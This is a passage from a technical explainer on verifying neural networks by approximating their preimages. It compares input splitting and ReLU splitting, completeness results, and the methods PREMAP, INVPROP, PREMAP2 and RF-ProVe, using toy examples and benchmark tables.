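- For x between −2 and 0, the first neuron is off. The second neuron's pre-activation lies in [−1, 1], so its upper edge gives y ≤ 0.5x + 1. Since y must be at least 1, x must be at least 0, and the only such input in this branch is 0.

The union of [0, 0.01] and {0} is exactly the preimage. One cut and one pass are enough to find it, which no finite number of passes on the whole domain could do.

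In the stalled example, the output set requires x₂ + |x₁| − x₁ ≥ 2 and x₂ + |x₁| + x₁ ≥ 2. The approximation stalled because the triangles allowed |x₁| = 2 at x₁ = 0. Splitting the input region at x₁ = 0 removes both triangles. Where x₁ ≥ 0, |x₁| = x₁, so the first constraint becomes x₂ ≥ 2. Where x₁ ≤ 0, |x₁| = −x₁, so the second constraint becomes x₂ ≥ 2. The two resulting boxes together are the true preimage, and the approximation ratio falls from 3 to 1.

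The union can also be tighter than the best convex set on a trained network. On the two-input classifier, the exact mixed-integer program reached a ratio of 1.47 without splitting, while INVPROP with input splitting reached 1.14.

### Dropping branches that contain no preimage

A worse cut of the toy domain, at x = −1, leaves a left branch from −2 to −1 where both neurons are off. The output there is always 0, so the branch contains no preimage. To find the smallest x, INVPROP bounds x + γ(1 − y) from below. Since y = 0 on this branch, the expression is x + γ, and its minimum is −2 + γ.

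At γ = 1.5, the bound is x ≥ −0.5 for every preimage input in this branch. But every input in the branch has x ≤ −1, so the branch contains no preimage inputs and the verifier can drop it. Raising γ further makes the bound as large as we like. This agrees with the usual convention that the minimum over an empty set is plus infinity, which Kotha and colleagues use for robustness proofs.

In general, if the linear program for a branch has no solution, its dual is unbounded. A verifier doesn't have to follow the bound to infinity, since any bound that contradicts the branch's own limits is a proof. Zhou and colleagues use a quicker test for a linear inequality gᵀx + h ≤ 0 that every relevant input must satisfy. If the box has centre x̂ and half-widths ε, the smallest value of the left side is

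gᵀx̂ + h − Σ|gⱼ|εⱼ.

If this number is positive, no input in the box satisfies the inequality.

Both tests can leave an empty branch undecided, because the relaxation may have solutions where the network has none. In the stalled example, suppose the verifier cuts x₂ at 1.5 instead of x₁ at 0. The lower branch contains no preimage, since the preimage starts at x₂ = 2. But x₁ still ranges from −2 to 2, so the triangles allow |x₁| = 2 at x₁ = 0. Both constraints then appear to hold even at x₂ = 0, so the verifier has to keep the branch.

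### Splitting on a neuron's sign

ReLU splitting branches on an unstable neuron instead of an input coordinate. In one branch, the neuron's pre-activation z is at least 0, so its output is z. In the other, z is at most 0, so its output is 0. Both cases are linear, so neither branch needs the triangle relaxation for that neuron.

The boundary between the branches is flat for a neuron in the first layer but can bend for a deeper one, because z is then a piecewise linear function of the input. An over-approximation can replace the constraint z ≥ 0 with the constraint that a linear upper bound on z is at least 0, which is true whenever z ≥ 0.

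The verifier must replace the ReLU with the right linear function and also enforce the sign that defines the branch. The table shows the result for the toy network when we fix both neurons and either ignore or enforce their signs.

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output y | Inputs allowed if signs are ignored | Inputs allowed if signs are enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2x + 1 | 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.01 | 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.01 |
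| off | on | x + 1 | 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.02 | x = 0 |
| on | off | x | 1 ≤ x ≤ 1.02 | none |
| off | off | 0 | none | none |

Without the signs, the union is [0, 0.02] and [1, 1.02]. It is still sound, but four times as long as the preimage, and it includes x = 1, where the actual output is 3. Nothing is left to split, so further branching can't help.

*Beta-CROWN* enforces the signs with multipliers β ≥ 0, which work like INVPROP's γ. The verifier adds βz to the function it is bounding from below if a neuron must be off, and subtracts βz if the neuron must be on. The extra term is never positive for inputs in the branch, so the bound remains valid.

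In the second row of the table, we find the largest x by bounding −x from below. The first neuron's pre-activation is x itself, so adding βx with β = 1 gives 0, and therefore x ≤ 0. In the third row, the first neuron must be on and the second off, so a lower bound on x comes from

x − β₁x + β₂(x + 1).

If β₁ = 1 + β₂, the terms in x cancel and leave β₂, which can be as large as we like. The dual is unbounded, so this branch is empty.

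Zhang and colleagues adapted these multipliers to preimages in PREMAP. On a digit classifier with six hidden layers of 100 neurons, they computed under-approximations of the correctly classified images within a pixel change of 0.07. The multipliers reduced the number of polytopes from 247 to 40 and the time from 131 to 29 seconds, at about the same coverage. They made almost no difference for over-approximations. In one test, the method needed 387 polytopes with or without them and took slightly longer with them. The optimised values of β stayed close to 0, which Zhang and colleagues suggest may be because the objective is nearly flat there.

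When the verifier fixes one neuron, it should also narrow the bounds of others. In the stalled example, suppose it fixes the neuron with pre-activation x₁ as on and enforces x₁ ≥ 0. If it keeps the old bounds of [−2, 2] for the other neuron, whose pre-activation is −x₁, that neuron's triangle still allows an output of 1 at x₁ = 0, and the verifier proves only x₂ ≥ 1. If it updates the bounds, it finds that the second neuron is off and proves x₂ ≥ 2. Splitting the second neuron would also work, but with more branches.

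### When finitely many branches settle a question

Suppose we want to know whether cᵀx ≥ b holds for every input in the preimage. If the verifier splits every unstable neuron, the network is linear in each remaining branch, so minimizing cᵀx over a branch is a linear program with no relaxation error. With N unstable neurons there are at most 2ᴺ branches, and the smallest of their minima is the true minimum over the preimage. The procedure is complete because a minimum of at least b proves the inequality, while a lower minimum is attained by an input in the preimage that violates it.

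This argument depends on the sign constraints. Every x in the toy preimage satisfies x ≤ 0.5, but a verifier that ignored the signs could not rule out inputs up to 1.02 and would have no neurons left to split, so it would have to return "unknown".

The argument also assumes that the verifier solves each linear program exactly, but INVPROP's gradient ascent only moves towards the best multipliers. The computed bound can therefore stay slightly below b forever if the true minimum equals b, although a nearly optimal bound is enough if the minimum is well above b. A linear programming solver could settle the remaining branches, but avoiding these solvers was one of INVPROP's advantages. Although 2ᴺ is finite, it is about 10³⁰ for 100 unstable neurons, so in practice the verifier has to settle most branches long before it has fixed every neuron.

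Input splitting has no such finite list of cases. Its enclosures converge on the preimage as the boxes shrink, but may never reach it. Suppose the toy network's domain is [−2, 1] and the verifier always halves the piece that contains 0. The cuts fall at −0.5, 0.25, −0.125, 0.0625 and so on. No cut is exactly 0, so the first neuron remains unstable in one piece, and its triangle always allows some negative inputs.

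With one pass per piece, the proven lower limit on x is −0.2 after one cut, −0.05 after three and −0.0125 after five. After nine cuts it is about −0.0008, which proves that x ≥ −0.001 throughout the preimage. It is also true that x ≥ 0, but no finite number of these cuts proves it. ReLU splitting proves this bound with the four cases in the table. Input splitting can therefore prove a linear claim that holds with a positive margin, but may run forever on one that holds with equality.

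### An exact answer is not always an exact set

Even if a verifier can compute the optimal bound on any linear function of the input, it finds the exact preimage only if it computes bounds in the right directions. Suppose a branch has no unstable neurons and its part of the preimage is the thin diagonal strip from earlier. If the verifier computes bounds only along the axes, its enclosure is the whole unit square, even if every bound is optimal. ReLU splitting can't tighten this enclosure because the branch has no unstable neurons to split.

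Input splitting helps here. If the verifier cuts the square into 10,000 squares with sides of 0.01 and keeps only those that overlap the strip, the ratio falls from about 50 to about 1.5. The two slanted half-spaces would still do better without any cuts.

PREMAP gets suitable directions from the network. For each inequality in the output set, Zhang and colleagues compute a linear function of the input that bounds the inequality's value, and use it to define a half-space. Once every ReLU in a branch has a known state, the linear function equals the value it bounds, so the half-spaces and the conditions that define the branch together give that part of the preimage exactly. INVPROP's user has to choose the directions, so even complete ReLU splitting would not guarantee an exact set unless the chosen directions happened to include those of the preimage's faces.

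### What the papers prove and what they tried

In the abstract of the first version of their paper, from February 2023, Kotha and colleagues wrote that branch and bound lets INVPROP "achieve completeness". In the final version, they changed this to "increase precision".

The later wording describes the experiments better. The preimage experiments used only input splitting, and the first version lists the lack of neuron and output splitting among its limitations. Kotha and colleagues write that input splitting gave the largest gains in their experiments, but they had not implemented neuron splitting, so this can hardly be a comparison between the two. The final version also says that the method can reduce the error "up to arbitrary precision", which fits input splitting but is a weaker claim than completeness.

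The original claim is defensible in theory for linear questions if the method adds ReLU splitting, enforces the sign of each split neuron's input, and solves the final linear programs exactly. α,β-CROWN includes both INVPROP and the β multipliers, but Kotha and colleagues did not test them together in their preimage experiments.

PREMAP has a formal completeness result for a different question, which is whether at least a proportion p of the inputs in a box give an output in the output set. The algorithm builds an under-approximation of the preimage, measures its volume and keeps splitting until the volume is large enough. According to Propositions 7 and 8, it is sound with input splitting, and both sound and complete with ReLU splitting for networks made of piecewise linear functions.

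The algorithm is sound with both kinds of splitting because it returns "true" only when the under-approximation fills at least a proportion p of the box, and the preimage contains the under-approximation. For completeness, Zhang and colleagues observe that the linear bounds are exact once every unstable neuron has a fixed state, so the under-approximation equals the preimage. If it still fills less than a proportion p of the box, the claim is false, and the algorithm can return "false".

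The printed algorithm guarantees less than the proofs in two ways. First, it returns "unknown" when it reaches a maximum number of iterations. Zhang and colleagues define a complete algorithm as one that never returns "unknown", so Proposition 8 requires a limit high enough for every necessary split. Second, it estimates volume, while the proof uses the exact volume. If the estimate comes from random samples, the algorithm could wrongly return "true" when the real share is just below p. The polytopes don't overlap, so adding up their exact volumes would avoid this, although finding those volumes takes a lot of computation in high dimensions.

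There is no completeness result for input splitting. The algorithm returns "false" only after it has settled every ReLU, and the toy network on [−2, 1] shows that cutting boxes in half may never settle them all.

### Choosing where to split

Zhang and colleagues prove that replacing a branch with its two halves never reduces the volume of the under-approximation, provided random variation in the optimisation doesn't interfere. But a split can still be useless. In the stalled example, both triangles stay the same however many times the verifier splits x₂.

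A common rule is to halve the range of the widest input. This works immediately in the stalled example, because x₁ has the wider range (4, compared with 3 for x₂) and its midpoint is 0. If x₂ ran from 0 to 5, the rule would cut x₂ first, which would not improve the triangles. Zhang and colleagues found that the rule improved preimage volumes slowly, so PREMAP instead tries cutting each input and uses sampled points to estimate which cut will help most.

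Zhang and colleagues compared PREMAP with the version of INVPROP in auto_LiRPA on three controllers. For one that guides an aircraft into formation, INVPROP used 205 polytopes and took 361 seconds to reach a ratio of 1.88, where a lower ratio means a tighter over-approximation. PREMAP reached 1.23 with 13 polytopes in 9 seconds. For a cart-pole controller, PREMAP took 6 seconds against INVPROP's 225, but INVPROP's over-approximation was tighter, with a ratio of 1.12 against 1.24. Zhang and colleagues attribute PREMAP's results to its choice of branches and cuts, and suggest combining it with INVPROP's tighter bounds.

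The choice between the two kinds of splitting usually depends on the number of inputs. Cutting every coordinate once gives 2ᵈ boxes for d inputs, which is 16 for a controller with four inputs and 2⁷⁸⁴ for a small image. In an image, halving the range of one pixel also barely narrows the range of a neuron's pre-activation, which can depend on hundreds of pixels. To choose which pixel to split, PREMAP's method would have to evaluate hundreds of candidates in parallel, which can exceed the memory of a graphics processor. Kotha and colleagues also expect their input splitting to be less effective in high dimensions.

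With few inputs, one input split can stabilise many neurons, while a ReLU split is sure to stabilise only one. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on small input regions, requiring under-approximations with coverage of at least 0.75.

| Controller | Polytopes, input splitting | Polytopes, ReLU splitting | Seconds, input splitting | Seconds, ReLU splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 106 | 4.2 | 12.6 |
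| Landing a spacecraft | 36 | 134 | 35.1 | 14.2 |
| Joining an aircraft formation | 2 | 226 | 3.6 | 34.9 |

Input splitting always needed fewer polytopes, but it was slower for the spacecraft because choosing each cut took longer. For the digit classifier, Zhang and colleagues used ReLU splitting, whose worst case grows with the number of unstable neurons rather than the number of pixels. For small changes to one image, many neurons are already stable.

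### Choosing which branch to examine next

Finding one input in a preimage proves that the preimage is not empty, so a verifier checking for emptiness should search first where such an input is likely. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) introduces Oliva, a method that ranks the branches. It favours branches that the verifier has already split many times, where less relaxation error remains, and branches whose bounds suggest a larger violation. In a small worked example, Oliva finds an unsafe input after examining five subproblems, while the usual first-come, first-served order takes seven.

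A second version of Oliva sometimes picks less promising branches early, in case the ranking is misleading. On 690 problems with image classifiers, the method was up to 80 times faster than existing approaches, and it helped most when there was an unsafe input to find. If there is none, the verifier still has to settle every branch. Someone who wants to enclose the whole preimage can't stop at the first member either, because every non-empty branch adds to the union.

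### Cutting away part of a branch

When Clip-and-Verify shrinks an input box to tighten the hidden neurons' bounds, it also removes part of a branch. If a forward verifier fails to prove f(x) ≥ 0 throughout a box, its linear lower bound on f may still be at least 0 in part of the box, which proves the claim there. Most verifiers discard this partial result and split the whole box, but Clip-and-Verify continues with only the shrunken box around the unproved part. That box over-approximates the preimage of the unsafe outputs, so the forward verifier is in effect enclosing a preimage.

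Zhou and colleagues found that it usually helps to split first and cut afterwards. For example, let x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and suppose the unproved part satisfies x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. This part touches every side of the square, so no smaller box contains it. But if the verifier first splits x₁ at 0.5, the unproved part of the right half has x₂ ≤ 0.5, so the verifier can discard the top-right quarter of the square. On a control benchmark called lsnc, cutting before the split reduced the number of subproblems by 35%, and cutting after it by 53%.

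The more thorough version, which also tightens individual neurons' bounds, reduced the number of subproblems on lsnc from 142 million to 5.3 million, but the total time only fell from 115 to 84 seconds because each subproblem took longer. On another benchmark, nn4sys, it halved the number of subproblems but increased the time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. The simpler version left more subproblems there but took only 1,194 seconds. The extra work can be worthwhile on harder problems. For the larger of two stability proofs for a simulated quadrotor, only the thorough version finished within three days, taking about 29 hours.

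The same cuts work with ReLU splitting. Each sign condition gives a linear inequality that the input must satisfy, and these inequalities accumulate as the verifier fixes more neurons. In one set of CIFAR-100 image-classification problems, at most 168 could be proved, and β-CROWN proved 119 within the time limit. Adding Clip-and-Verify raised this to 126. Also adding BICCOS, which derives extra constraints from earlier branches, raised it to 131, leaving up to 37 provable problems unproved when time ran out.

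## Approximating from inside and measuring the share of inputs

PREMAP's completeness result concerned quantitative properties, which are claims that at least a proportion p of the inputs in a box give an output in the output set. Such a claim can hold even if some inputs in the box give outputs outside that set. Zhang and colleagues set p at 0.9 in their tests of these properties.

### Why the bound has to come from inside

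In the toy network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + 1) on the domain [−2, 2], the inputs from 0 to 2 give y ≥ 1, which is half of the domain. The triangle relaxation gives the over-approximation [−1.2, 2], which covers 80% of the domain because it also includes the inputs between −1.2 and 0, where y < 1.

The 80% is only an upper limit on the share. An over-approximation that filled 95% of a box could not prove that the share is at least 90%, since the true share might be 85%. That proof needs an under-approximation, which is a set without any bad inputs. In the toy network, y is never below 2x + 1, so y ≥ 1 wherever x ≥ 0. The interval [0, 2] is therefore an under-approximation, and it proves that the share is at least 50%.

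Another way to under-approximate the preimage is to over-approximate the inputs that give the opposite outputs and remove them from the box. If y ≤ 1, then 2x + 1 ≤ 1, so x ≤ 0. Every other input gives y > 1, and those inputs fill half the domain. When several inequalities define the output set, an output that violates any one of them is outside the set, so this method computes one over-approximation for each inequality and removes them all. Zhang and colleagues used it to get under-approximations from INVPROP. The result is a box with polytopes cut out of it, which is harder to describe and measure than a list of polytopes.

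### Half-spaces from the network's own bounds

PREMAP builds both kinds of approximation directly. It writes each output inequality as gᵢ(x) ≥ 0, where gᵢ is the network with one extra linear layer at the end. For "lot 1 scores at least as high as lot 2", that layer computes the difference between the two scores. Backward bound propagation then gives two linear functions of the input that enclose gᵢ throughout the box:

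Lᵢ(x) ≤ gᵢ(x) ≤ Uᵢ(x).

If Lᵢ(x) ≥ 0 then gᵢ(x) ≥ 0, so the points in the box that satisfy Lᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every i form an under-approximation. If gᵢ(x) ≥ 0 then Uᵢ(x) ≥ 0, so the points in the box that satisfy Uᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every i form an over-approximation. Each approximation is a single polytope, the intersection of the box with one half-space per output inequality.

The toy network shows how the two relate. Let the output set be 1 ≤ y ≤ 1.02 again, and suppose that earlier splits have left the piece from −0.01 to 0.04. The second neuron is on throughout, and the first is unstable, so

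2x + 1 ≤ y ≤ 1.8x + 1.008.

- For the under-approximation, the lower line has to be at least 1 and the upper line at most 1.02. This gives 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.0067, with a coverage of 0.67.
- For the over-approximation, the upper line has to be at least 1 and the lower line at most 1.02. This gives −0.0044 ≤ x ≤ 0.01, with an approximation ratio of 1.44.

Zhang and colleagues apply the same steps to a parking network, in which lot 1 is the square where both coordinates lie between 0 and 1. The lower function for "lot 1 beats lot 2" is −4.12x₁ + x₂ + 2.98. It is about −0.23 at (0.9, 0.5), so the under-approximation excludes that point even though it is in lot 1. The upper function, −12.23x₁ − x₂ + 15.18, is still positive at (1.1, 0.5), so the over-approximation includes that point, which is outside the lot.

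The under-approximation can be empty on a large box. Over the whole toy domain, the lower lines guarantee y ≥ 1 only for x ≥ 0, and the upper line 1.25x + 2.5 guarantees y ≤ 1.02 only for x ≤ −1.184, so no input satisfies both conditions. PREMAP therefore splits the box and builds a polytope in each piece. Because the pieces overlap only at shared walls, the result is a disjoint union of polytopes, and its volume is the sum of their volumes.

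When PREMAP splits on a deep neuron, the boundary between the two pieces can bend. To under-approximate the preimage, PREMAP can replace this boundary with two flat ones. On one side, it keeps only the points where a linear lower bound on the neuron's pre-activation is at least 0. On the other, it keeps only the points where a linear upper bound is at most 0. The two polytopes stay disjoint, but they miss any part of the preimage that lies between the flat boundaries.

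### Making the polytopes fill the preimage

A forward verifier adjusts the slopes α to raise the minimum of a bound over the box. This suits worst-case questions, but a bound with a higher minimum can still give a smaller polytope. PREMAP instead adjusts the slopes to optimize the polytope's volume, which it estimates from random points.

The obvious estimate is the proportion of sampled points where every Lᵢ is at least 0. Gradient ascent can't use it, since a small change in a slope usually moves no point across a boundary and the count stays the same. PREMAP replaces the yes-or-no test with the sigmoid function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. It also replaces the minimum of the Lᵢ with a smooth approximation, −log Σ exp(−Lᵢ). With N points xⱼ in a piece C, the objective for an under-approximation is to maximise

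(vol(C)/N) Σⱼ σ(−log Σᵢ exp(−Lᵢ(xⱼ))).

Each point's term simplifies to 1/(1 + Σᵢ exp(−Lᵢ(xⱼ))). Suppose two inequalities have lower functions equal to 2 and −1 at some point. The point is outside the polytope, and its score is 0.26. If a change of slope raises the −1 to −0.1, the point is still outside, but its score rises to 0.45, so the score guides the optimiser in the right direction. For an over-approximation, PREMAP uses the upper functions and minimises the same expression.

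PREMAP also uses sampling to guide the splitting. It next splits the piece with the largest estimated difference in volume between its polytope and its part of the preimage. With input splitting, it tries halving the piece along each input, builds the polytopes for both halves and keeps the cut with the best smoothed score. An earlier version compared plain volumes, but early in a run every candidate cut could leave the under-approximation empty, which made all the scores zero and the choice arbitrary. Across three controllers, the smoothed score reduced the number of polytopes in under-approximations by 43.6% on average and the time by 51.0%. The reductions for over-approximations were similar.

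With ReLU splitting, PREMAP selects the unstable neuron that divides the piece most evenly, estimated by counting the sampled points on each side. This takes only one run of the network on the samples, but an even division doesn't necessarily remove much relaxation error.

### PREMAP against INVPROP

INVPROP's main idea is to use the output constraint to tighten the bounds on hidden neurons, which PREMAP does not do. Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on the parking task, where the figures are averages over the four lots, and on Lunarlander, a controller that lands a spacecraft.

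| Task | Approximation | INVPROP | PREMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | over | ratio 1.059 in 0.84 s | ratio 1.081 in 1.15 s |
| Parking | under | coverage 0.909 in 2.40 s | coverage 0.945 in 1.12 s |
| Lunarlander | over | ratio 1.378 in 358 s | ratio 1.247 in 50 s |
| Lunarlander | under | coverage 0.756 in 325 s | coverage 0.759 in 8 s |

INVPROP did better than PREMAP on the parking over-approximations. Zhang and colleagues credit its tighter intermediate bounds, which reduce the number of splits it needs. Its over-approximations were only slightly tighter, though, and PREMAP stops as soon as its estimated ratio falls below a target, here 1.10. It stopped at 1.081, and more splits would have lowered the ratio further.

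On Lunarlander the order is reversed. INVPROP used 221 polytopes for its over-approximation and still missed the target of 1.25, while PREMAP met it with 90. For the under-approximation, INVPROP used 256 polytopes and PREMAP used 12. As with the other two controllers, Zhang and colleagues think PREMAP's choice of pieces and cuts outweighed INVPROP's tighter bounds.

That reading is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. The two programs differ in how they split, how they bound hidden neurons, what they optimise and where their half-spaces come from, and the comparison changes all of these at once. The hybrid that Zhang and colleagues propose but leave to future work would allow a cleaner test, because it would differ from PREMAP only in the bounds inside each piece.

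### Under-approximations for images

For the MNIST digit classifier, PREMAP splits on neurons. Zhang and colleagues asked which altered versions of an image the network still classifies correctly, first when every pixel can change slightly and then when a small patch can take any values. In the first case, raising the permitted change per pixel from 0.06 to 0.07 multiplies the volume of the 784-pixel region by roughly 10⁵².

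They ran each test with and without Lagrangian optimisation, the paper's term for using multipliers β to enforce the sign of each split neuron. At a change of 0.06 the network needed only two polytopes either way, and at 0.07 the multipliers gave the large saving described earlier. The harder cases are below.

| Permitted change | Coverage without β | Coverage with β | Polytopes without and with β | Seconds without and with β |
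|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 on every pixel | 0.751 | 0.751 | 522, 290 | 306, 218 |
| 0.09 on every pixel | 0.165 | 0.751 | 733, 563 | 507, 366 |
| 4 × 4 patch, centre | 0.382 | 0.427 | 678, 678 | 456, 514 |
| 8 × 7 patch, corner | 0.033 | 0.214 | 956, 954 | 489, 677 |

The run at 0.09 reached its target of 0.75 only with the multipliers. They helped less with patches, and neither patch run in the table got near the target. A 3 × 3 patch in the centre needed only one polytope, so the difficulty rises very steeply with patch size. Zhang and colleagues suspect that central pixels influence more neurons and so leave more of them unstable.

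These shares describe random changes to an image. A network that is right for 99% of the region may still be wrong for the change an attacker looks for, and in a region with hundreds of dimensions even a tiny share can contain many different inputs.

### What is proved and what is sampled

Rounding errors aside, PREMAP proves that every input in an under-approximation gives an output in the target set. Every slope between 0 and 1 and every β ≥ 0 gives valid linear bounds, so an unlucky sample or poor optimisation can make a polytope small but can't put a bad input into it.

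The reported coverage is an estimate, as is the volume in the printed stopping test, as noted in the discussion of completeness. This matters most for claims about the share of inputs. In one example, a cart is to the right of centre and moving right while its pole tilts right, and the controller should push left. PREMAP's reported coverage of these situations was 90.0%, with 11 polytopes after 12.1 seconds. It was also 90.0% for Lunarlander, with 120 polytopes after 429 seconds, and 90.8% for an aircraft-avoidance network, with 6 polytopes after 5.6 seconds.

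If such a figure comes from 10,000 random points, its standard error is 0.3 percentage points, so when the reported share is 90.0%, the true share could easily be 89.7%. The stopping rule also biases the result upwards. The program re-estimates the volume after each split and stops the first time the estimate passes 90%, so it has several chances to stop on an overestimate. Drawing a fresh sample after the program stops would remove that bias. About 91% of 10,000 new points would need to land in the polytopes to give 99.9% confidence that the true share is at least 90%.

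But if a statistical guarantee is enough, one can run the network on the random points without building polytopes. This gives a more accurate estimate of the share, because it also counts inputs that produce the given output but lie outside the polytopes. An under-approximation proves a minimum share only when someone computes its volume exactly, which is hard in high dimensions.

The same gap appears in a comparison with the verifier α,β-CROWN. For one digit image with changes of up to 0.04 per pixel, the verifier returned "unknown" after 267 seconds. In 3 seconds, PREMAP found two polytopes that covered the whole region "up to sampling error". This doesn't prove that the image is robust, because robustness requires that no bad input exists, and a sample can miss a small gap between the polytopes and the edge of the region. To prove robustness, one would have to show that the lower functions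 are never negative in either piece.

Boxes avoid the volume problem because a box's volume is the product of its side lengths. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) splits the input domain into boxes and uses bound propagation to sort them. Boxes proven to satisfy the property raise the lower bound on the share of inputs that satisfy it, boxes proven to violate it lower the upper bound, and the method splits the rest again.

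To estimate the share of inputs with y ≥ 1 in the toy network, we can split the input range from −2 to 2 into four boxes of length 1. The two boxes from 0 to 2 satisfy the property, and the box from −2 to −1 violates it. The box from −1 to 0 is undecided because y reaches 1 at its right-hand end. The share is therefore between 50% and 75%. Repeatedly halving the undecided box lowers the upper bound to 62.5%, then 56.25%, and so on towards 50%.

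These bounds are guaranteed except for rounding errors, which Boetius and colleagues do not account for. The method also handles inputs that are not equally likely, provided there is a formula for the probability of a box. On a robustness problem for aircraft-avoidance networks with five inputs, it took 21 seconds on average, compared with a reported 33 minutes for an earlier method. On their own benchmark, with one to eight inputs, it solved seven of eight problems within an hour. The method relies on input splitting, so it does not scale to images.

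### What PREMAP2 changed

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) extends PREMAP to larger networks. These include convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across an image and tend to have many more neurons. The new program, PREMAP2, keeps the polytopes and the ReLU splitting but changes most of the rest of the method.

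PREMAP2 differs from PREMAP most in how it chooses which neuron to split. It scores each neuron mainly by how much relaxation error the neuron contributes to the final bound, using a weighted mix of four measures, whereas PREMAP looked for an even division. In tests of many combinations, the even-division rule was associated with slower progress. PREMAP2 also saves computation by skipping the computationally heavy optimisation on pieces that appear settled from the samples. When it is building an under-approximation, for example, it skips a piece if none of the inputs sampled there belong to the preimage.

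After each split, PREMAP2 carries the new sign condition back to earlier layers and to the input, where it may narrow other bounds. This resembles INVPROP's use of the output constraint. In a test that switched off PREMAP2's improvements one at a time, this step had only a minor effect, partly because the extra computation cancelled some of the gain, especially in convolutional networks. The result is weak evidence that PREMAP's proposed hybrid with INVPROP might help little on large networks, though a sign condition on one neuron differs from the output constraint.

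Björklund and colleagues tested the program on traffic signs in which a patch of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels could take any colours. The table shows how many under-approximations reached a coverage of 0.9 within ten minutes, excluding the cases that no method needed to split. It includes the box method of Boetius and colleagues for comparison.

| Network | PREMAP | PREMAP2 | Box method |
|---|---|---|---|
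| Fully connected | 32% | 79% | 4% |
| Convolutional | 30% | 68% | 5% |

PREMAP2 also greatly outperformed PREMAP on controllers, but that test forced both programs to split on neurons, which works poorly for low-dimensional problems. For the controller that guides an aircraft into formation, PREMAP covered none of the preimage in ten minutes and PREMAP2 covered 46.5%. Zhang and colleagues report that the original PREMAP had reached 75% on the same problem in about three minutes by splitting on inputs instead of neurons, although on different hardware.

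PREMAP estimated volumes from a fixed set of sample points, which it divided among ever smaller pieces, so after ten even splits each piece would have about a thousandth of them. PREMAP2 draws new points when a piece runs low. It also reports confidence intervals because the estimated volumes, Björklund and colleagues write, "are not exact". It computes the intervals by bootstrapping, which means redrawing from the existing sample many times and measuring how much the result varies. With 2,000 points, most 90% intervals were less than one percentage point wide.

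A sampled estimate can fall outside proven bounds, as it did in a fairness test by Björklund and colleagues. They used a tiny network that predicts whether a person has a high income, and weighted the sample points to match a model of the population. PREMAP2 split both hidden neurons, so its polytopes were exact and only their volumes were uncertain. It estimated that the network predicts a high income for 69.5% of men, but the box method proved that the figure is between 67.8% and 68.8%. The estimate was probably off because the weighting left the sample about as informative as one with 7% as many points.

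For a larger network, PREMAP2's average upper bound for women was 53.2% and its average lower bound for men was 66.9%. The box method ran out of time and its bounds were wider. Björklund and colleagues conclude that this network always breaks their fairness limit, a difference of 0.15. But PREMAP2's averages only support a difference of at least 0.137, and even that isn't proved because the volumes are estimated by sampling.

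### Accepting boxes on statistical evidence

If sampling is needed to estimate the volume anyway, it can also be used to test containment. RF-ProVe, the method in Marzari and colleagues' 2025 paper, finds boxes that seem to lie inside the preimage and tests each one with random inputs, without computing bounds on any neuron.

The boxes come from decision trees. A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of questions such as "is x₁ below 0.3?", so the inputs that end up at the same leaf form a box. Marzari and colleagues run the network on 20,000 random inputs, label each by whether its output is in the output set, and train many shallow trees on random selections of these examples. Every leaf that contains only positive examples becomes a candidate. Some candidates look pure only because few examples landed in them, so RF-ProVe draws n new inputs from the box and keeps it only if all of them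 have the property. The rule for n is

n ≥ ln δ / ln R,

where R is the smallest acceptable share of good inputs in a box and δ is the accepted risk of error. The reasoning is short. If the true share p is below R, the chance that n independent inputs all pass is pⁿ, which is less than Rⁿ. The rule makes Rⁿ at most δ. For R = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, ln δ is −6.908 and ln R is −0.01005, so n has to be at least 687.3, or 688 inputs. The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula, and neither does the size of the network.

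Marzari and colleagues used R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001 in their main experiments. These settings require 1,379 inputs per box. They compared RF-ProVe with PREMAP and with their earlier method ε-ProVe, which sorts the domain with a single tree.

| Task | Pieces: PREMAP | Pieces: ε-ProVe | Pieces: RF-ProVe | Seconds: PREMAP | Seconds: ε-ProVe | Seconds: RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft avoidance | 15 | 122 | 15 | 12.8 | 0.65 | 0.3 |
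| Pole on a cart | 66 | 72 | 22 | 32 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Lunarlander | 97 | 440 | 42 | 85 | 12 | 59 |
| Aircraft formation | 1,002 | 4,929 | 136 | 656 | 260 | 66 |

All three methods met their coverage targets on the first three tasks. On the last task, the target was 90%. RF-ProVe reached 90.1%, while PREMAP reached 78.7% and ε-ProVe 85.0% before running into memory problems. At most 0.3% of the inputs in RF-ProVe's boxes were wrong. Much of this accuracy came from testing the candidates. Without the tests, the error on the last two tasks was about 3.5%. ε-ProVe was faster on two of the tasks, so RF-ProVe's more consistent advantage is that it produces short lists of boxes, which are easier for a person to read.

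PREMAP's sets contain only inputs that lead to the given output, so the speeds are not directly comparable. The statistical guarantee also has several limits.

The risk δ applies to each box separately. With 136 boxes, the chance that at least one falls short of R could be over 10%. Marzari and colleagues had dealt with this in ε-ProVe, whose rule covers m boxes jointly with confidence α:

n ≥ ln(1 − α^(1/m)) / ln R.

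For 136 boxes, R = 0.995 and 99.9% confidence, this gives 2,359 inputs per box. That is about 70% more than RF-ProVe draws, a modest increase for a statement about the whole list.

RF-ProVe also accepts a box without testing it on new inputs if the box already contains n positive training examples. The tree placed the box's walls to keep negative examples out, so those training examples are not an independent test, and the derivation above does not cover them. Drawing new inputs every time would fix this. Overlap between boxes is a similar but smaller problem. The proof adds up the volumes as if the boxes were disjoint, but the program removes only boxes that lie entirely inside others, so wrong inputs could make up more than 0.5% of the union.

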